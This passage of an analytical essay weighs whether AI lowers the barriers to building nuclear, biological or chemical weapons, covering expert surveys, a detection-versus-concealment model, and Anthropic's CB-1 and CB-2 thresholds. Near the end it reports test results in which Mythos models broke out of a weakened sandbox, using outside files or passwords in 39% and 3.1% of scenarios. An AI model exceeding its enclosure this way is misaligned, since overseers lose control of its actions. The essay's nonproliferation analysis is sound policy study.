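No repeat of the trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. After seeing the first results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These low forecasts may be an overreaction to one surprising trial. The same forecasters had expected too much of AI in the laboratory, but on written tests AI has tended to improve faster than most forecasters expect. Much depends on whether the better advice that Rodriguez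 and colleagues found in newer models also helps beginners in the laboratory.

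## Can AI ease the barriers of engineering, materials and organisation?

The beginners in Active Site's trial worked in a laboratory that somebody else had built, stocked and paid for. A weapons programme has to arrange all of this itself, and then coordinate the work of hundreds or thousands of people. The evidence on whether AI would help with this is weaker than the evidence from laboratory trials. It consists mainly of expert opinion, one mathematical model, companies' tests of their own products, and civilian projects that resemble parts of a weapons programme.

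For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons how AI might affect each stage of a programme over the next five to ten years. A US Defense Department agency funded the research, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published it in January 2026. Most core questions received 17 to 53 answers, mainly from people in the United States and allied countries. The specialists broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser" and would help people with skill and money more than people without them.

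The people who made these forecasts had seen only models from 2025 and earlier. The virologists who predicted the results of Active Site's trial greatly overestimated how well beginners would do, and other specialists' forecasts may be just as far off, whether too high or too low. The table lists what AI could plausibly change.

| Barrier | What AI could change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering calculation | Faster design and simulation, with fewer specialists | Good in civilian work; for advanced weapons, it depends on data that few states have |
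| Troubleshooting | Suggested causes for a fault, if somebody can describe it properly | Strong on written tests, mixed in the laboratory |
| Planning | Schedules, comparisons of options, warnings about missing steps | Mostly expert opinion |
| Coordination of staff | Fewer people to coordinate | Company claims about software projects |
| Manufacture | Better control of machines, easier design of ordinary parts | Experts expect modest gains, and doubt them for the most specialised parts |
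| Testing | More information from each test | AI needs test data and cannot replace it |
| Controlled materials | Nothing directly, though it may help to hide or expose purchases | Broad agreement that advice cannot supply fissile material |

Fissile material is the clearest limit on how much AI can help. Bajema and Zarka's specialists thought AI might help operators find faults in an enrichment plant and run it more efficiently, but a country has to build the plant first. In Libya, a chatbot might have helped technicians repair some of their broken laboratory instruments, but it could not have given them a steady electricity supply. But if Kemp is right that most countries could already build a simple centrifuge, many of them have little need of AI for this stage.

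In manufacturing, AI has begun to produce designs that work as hardware. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 model designed three working electronic devices from a one-paragraph request, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). One was a home voice assistant, an ordinary product with many published examples to learn from. There are few such examples for parts that only a weapons programme needs, and someone still has to make those parts to a demanding standard.

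### A race between hiding and finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that AI could have a large effect on the spread of nuclear weapons because it may soon replace scarce expertise. This could happen faster than governments improve their ability to detect secret programmes, though the paper does not claim to know which will improve faster. Companies improve AI continuously because it is profitable, whereas inspectors and intelligence agencies have tended to get better tools only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

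Allison and Herzog turn this argument into a model with two scores. P measures how well technology helps a country build a bomb in secret, and D measures how well other countries can detect the attempt. P starts at 20, grows quickly and levels off towards 120, a limit they set because even perfect designs do not remove physical constraints. D starts at 50 and rises in steps, by five points after three years and four more after seven. The chance of detection depends on the gap, P − D. In the model, governments start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The expected number of undetected attempts is that rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over ten years.

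The table shows results for three speeds of progress. In the "moonshot" version, governments invest early in detection and D rises by 12, 10 and 10 points. In the version with opportunism, the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold once P is far ahead. The paper gives the first crossing date, and the other two follow from its equations.

| Scenario | P doubles in about | P overtakes D after | Undetected attempts in ten years | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
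|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts in the decade means about a one in three chance of at least one, and 1.44 means about three in four. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progresses moderately. If AI progresses very fast, they think governments would do better to control the technology itself or reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

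In the model, the chance of detection is about 98% when D is ten points ahead of P and about 12% when D is ten points behind, so detection drops sharply around the time P overtakes D. After that, about 0.045 undetected attempts accumulate each year (the rate of 0.05, less the 10% that detectors always catch). Multiplying 0.045 by the years left in the decade gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the published results. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D, and that date depends on the inputs.

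| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 20 and 50 | Assumed, to reflect a general view that detection is well ahead |
| Growth of P | Doubling in 36, 25 or 7 months | Measured trends, but in 3D printing, computer chips and general AI |
| Steps in D | +5 and +4, or +12, +10 and +10 | Assumed, by analogy with past improvements |
| Effect of the gap on detection | Steep curve | Set with an IAEA target of about 90% in mind, not a measured success rate |
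| Minimum chance of detection | 10% | Assumed |
| Rate of attempts | 0.05 a year | Assumed, then checked against secret programmes discovered since 1991 |
| Extra attempts when P is far ahead | Up to fourfold | Assumed |

Nobody has measured how fast AI improves a country's ability to hide a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog borrow growth rates from other technologies, and the fastest rate is for general AI, which may advance quickly at mathematics and programming without making an enrichment plant any easier to hide. They note that detection has long focused on the production of fissile material because the final assembly of a weapon is hard to observe. AI would help most with design work, which was already easy to hide, and least with the plants that inspectors and satellite analysts look for.

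The check on the rate of attempts is also weak, because it counts the secret programmes that other countries found, while the model is supposed to estimate how many they will miss.

The model's largest omission is that undetected projects can fail. Allison and Herzog count every undetected attempt as a success, but a programme like Libya's could have stayed secret for another decade without producing a bomb. Only three of the ten projects on Hymans's list that began after 1970 succeeded. At that rate, the fastest scenario would produce 0.12 hidden arsenals rather than 0.40. This comparison is rough, because outsiders helped to stop some of those ten projects and AI might raise the success rate. Whether AI would raise it is the point in dispute, and the model cannot be used to determine that.

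The ten-year limit also makes the moonshot look more effective than it is. With limited AI, early investment in detection appears to cut the risk by 98%, and the paper describes P as never catching up, but under its own equation P overtakes D about four months after the decade ends. The paper also claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. Its equations imply a fall of about 6%, which agrees much better with its separate sensitivity analysis.

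Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way to organise thinking and not a forecast, so its percentages are not evidence that AI will produce hidden arsenals. The model is still useful for showing that a given improvement in detection is worth more if it comes early, which would hold for a wide range of assumptions.

### Montgomery's small net effect

Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect because governments react to new ways of acquiring nuclear weapons, as they did after Iraq and Khan. He borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which each side's response limits the effect of the other's move.

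He thinks AI initially looks more useful for detecting weapons programmes than for building weapons, though the results have been uneven. One attempt to find signs of nuclear programmes in news articles missed risks that were already known. Analysts may also hesitate to trust a system that cannot explain its conclusions, and a government could use AI to create fake evidence to hide its programme. He mainly discusses software that searches for weapons programmes and says little about chatbots that advise the people running such programmes, which is Allison and Herzog's main worry.

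Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from the hardware in Montgomery's historical cases because companies sell general-purpose AI everywhere, so a state will probably already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison fits AI itself fairly well but is much weaker for the rest of a nuclear programme, which requires skills, such as casting plutonium, that people do not learn as hobbyists.

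The argument that AI can ease these barriers is stronger against Montgomery's account of adoption. Khan's stolen plans did not show Pakistan's engineers which changes were safe. A language model can answer questions, and might suggest how to adapt a design to the resources a country has. This would help if the answers were right and the engineers could recognise wrong ones.

Montgomery's forecast also depends on governments reacting in time. They had years to tighten their controls after Iraq's programme was discovered. If AI made a large difference within two or three years, governments might not react until after the first new bomb, even if AI's net effect in the long run was small.

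### Does general skill carry over to weapons?

The disagreement is partly about whether an AI model needs data about weapons to help make them. Allison and Herzog think it may not, because companies train general models to be good at mathematics, programming and science, and some of that ability should carry over to weapons engineering.

Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, thinks data matters much more. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he argues that AI could speed up weapons design, but only with extensive records of how real weapons performed. The United States has the most such records, and Russia, Britain and France might gain too, so "the rich will get richer". He expects that AI without such data will change little about which countries get the bomb. He sees China as a possible exception because it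 has the money and computers but has carried out far fewer tests than the United States or Russia, so new test data could let it improve its designs very quickly.

Both sides could be right about different weapons. The Nth Country Experiment needed only public information, so a general AI model could presumably help with a basic bomb design without secret data. But the experiment's three physicists managed without AI, which suggests that basic design was not the main barrier. Long's argument is stronger for compact modern warheads, which depend much more on test results.

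The Federation's report has little else on acquiring a bomb. It summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than sixty specialists, who spent most of their time on the use of AI to operate existing arsenals. They generally considered using AI in research and development less risky than using it to advise leaders on whether to launch, because a mistake in a crisis could start a war.

### Design software and automated laboratories

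Biologists can do more of their work on a computer than nuclear engineers can, so AI can help with more of it. Specialised programs predict the shapes of proteins or propose new ones. Until recently, using these programs took considerable skill. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents can now run some of them. These agents write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In one civilian project, agents built a workflow that used such programs to design small antibody fragments, and the fragments worked.

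AI could make design tools usable by less experienced researchers and let experts try many more designs. The second effect may be larger, because an expert who used to examine ten designs can examine a thousand and knows which are worth testing.

Somebody still has to test them. In the early examples Righetti and colleagues describe, AI chooses the experiments while people do the physical work. Companies are trying to automate the physical work too, with robots that prepare samples and send the AI the results, but Righetti and colleagues treat this mostly as a future possibility. An automated laboratory could repeat a standard procedure far more consistently than Active Site's beginners did, and it could record small changes that human staff forget to write down. That would ease two of the Soviet programme's problems.

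Automation would not remove the need for experienced people. Bajema and Zarka's specialists expected it to create new kinds of tacit knowledge, because somebody has to set up the machines, keep them running and notice when a result makes no sense. Living material also varies in ways that interfere with a fixed routine. Automation is further behind in chemistry because many reactions need complicated conditions and safety measures that keep people involved.

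AI has even less data to learn from for the later stages of a biological weapons programme. Drug companies produce huge amounts of data on how proteins behave, but Bajema and Zarka observe that turning an organism into a weapon has no civilian use and has generated little data. As in the five-stage calculation, better tools for the early stages would leave most of the difficulty in place.

### Who gains most?

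Novices probably gain least from AI at this level, because they have no organisation for it to improve. Several of Bajema and Zarka's interviewees said that people who need AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers. Poorly funded groups also have to rely on public chatbots, whereas a state can pay for a specialised model, gather data for it, and hire people to check its output.

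The report is less consistent about who benefits most from AI. Its general conclusions favour states with skilled staff and resources. In its section on biology, the greatest benefit goes both to state programmes and to a middle group of competent scientists who know nothing about weapons. For chemical weapons, people with some training in chemistry benefit most. For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI may matter more to countries starting a programme than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs, but Long says nearly the opposite.

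Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain. The United States might use AI to improve a warhead by a few per cent without increasing the number of nuclear states. A new programme might save two years of calculation but still wait ten years for its fissile material. In biology, the middle group deserves the most attention, because a competent microbiologist may become much more dangerous by filling one gap in their knowledge. Endo, the virologist who struggled with bacteria, was in roughly this position, although Asahara was also an obstacle.

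In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Much legitimate work on vaccines would also fit that description. The case does not establish that anyone meant to build a weapon or that Claude would have made a difference.

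States also have trouble integrating AI. Bajema and Zarka note that AI engineers and weapons scientists rarely work in the same institution, and that bureaucracy and differences in training and work culture can keep them apart. A ministry that cannot get its uranium and plutonium teams to cooperate may have the same trouble when it adds a team of programmers.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how dangerous a model is in chemistry and biology. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. The company itself runs most of the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed one.

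Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds anyway, according to gentic.news.

Anthropic reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) says the model's weaknesses "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise".

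A model can significantly help a well-resourced group and still fall short of CB-2, apparently because of how CB-2 is defined. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. It now requires a model that could do the work of world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". As ConductAtlas describes it, the new wording sounds harder to meet. The change had appeared by the end of May, before the judgements of June and September.

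The newest card, from November 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and again puts the model below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a technical report with the model's help. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

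But no report has yet scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but cited papers with little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. The teams produced in two days what might have taken three weeks, but the result was still not very workable. The estimates of time saved deserve some caution because they come from graders and participants, not from a comparison with a group working without AI.

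thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, criticises the company's dependence on tests that need a lot of human effort. Such tests are slow to repeat, and Anthropic released several models in the autumn of 2026 alone.

CB-1 is the more relevant threshold for mature weapons because they are not novel. Anthropic now treats its leading models as having crossed it, partly as a precaution. One of the leading developers therefore no longer relies on its models being too weak to help someone make a known weapon, though this does not mean that anyone has used a model to do so.

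Anthropic limits access to its model for biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. A government that runs its own laboratories might find it easier than a terrorist would to pass as a legitimate applicant.

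### AI instead of staff

A government might try to avoid the management failures that ruined so many programmes by employing fewer people. AI agents could do much of the calculation, planning and record-keeping. The programme would then depend less on scientists who might emigrate, as Yugoslavia's did, or exaggerate their progress to win a leader's favour. A small team with many agents would also be easier to hide than a staff of thousands. This is conjecture, and the closest evidence comes from software and mathematics.

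According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic claims that its newest models can work alone for hours or days and coordinate other agents. About a thousand agents reportedly spent 30 hours turning a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, with little human help. This task is unusually favourable because a computer can test every step immediately and little is lost when an attempt fails. People in a weapons programme may wait months for an experiment and then disagree about what it showed.

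Even AI companies have not replaced their own staff. Anthropic wrote in September that Opus 5.5 was still far from substituting for its researchers and engineers. METR later estimated, according to thezvi, that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as three. That is a large effect, but some of the world's best AI engineers achieved it in the field where their tools are strongest. A weapons ministry trying to replace metallurgists with AI should expect a smaller benefit for now.

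AI might be more useful as a second opinion for the ruler. Perón had nobody he trusted to check Richter's claim to have achieved nuclear fusion, and a good chatbot could have told him why physicists would doubt it. Hussein Kamel might have learned from one that 45 days was too short to build a centrifuge, which Obeidi was afraid to tell him. But Saddam's scientists hid their delays, and an AI system that relied on their reports would have missed those delays too. A leader who punishes people for bad news may not welcome it from a machine either.

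Agents could also make meddling by rulers worse. In Hymans's theory, programmes do well when professionals control their own work. Experienced engineers may delay a foolish order, work around it or persuade someone to withdraw it. A ruler who could give orders to a thousand obedient agents would face less of this resistance and could quickly waste a lot of effort.

Using a commercial model would also make it harder to keep a programme secret, because its questions would go to a foreign company that might notice them, as Anthropic did with the scientists it blocked. Khan's customers faced a similar risk when they bought their equipment from a single network that Western intelligence had infiltrated. A government could avoid this by running a freely available model on its own computers, although the best models are usually not freely available.

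Agents do not always stay within their limits, either. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened enclosure, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the enclosure in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Even at the lower rate, a single agent that went outside its limits could expose a secret programme.

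The physical work would still need people. AI agents could replace some of the planners and clerks around a team like the one at Stepnogorsk. They could replace the scientists who came to help the team only if they had robots that could do the work or a way to learn what those scientists knew but had never written down.
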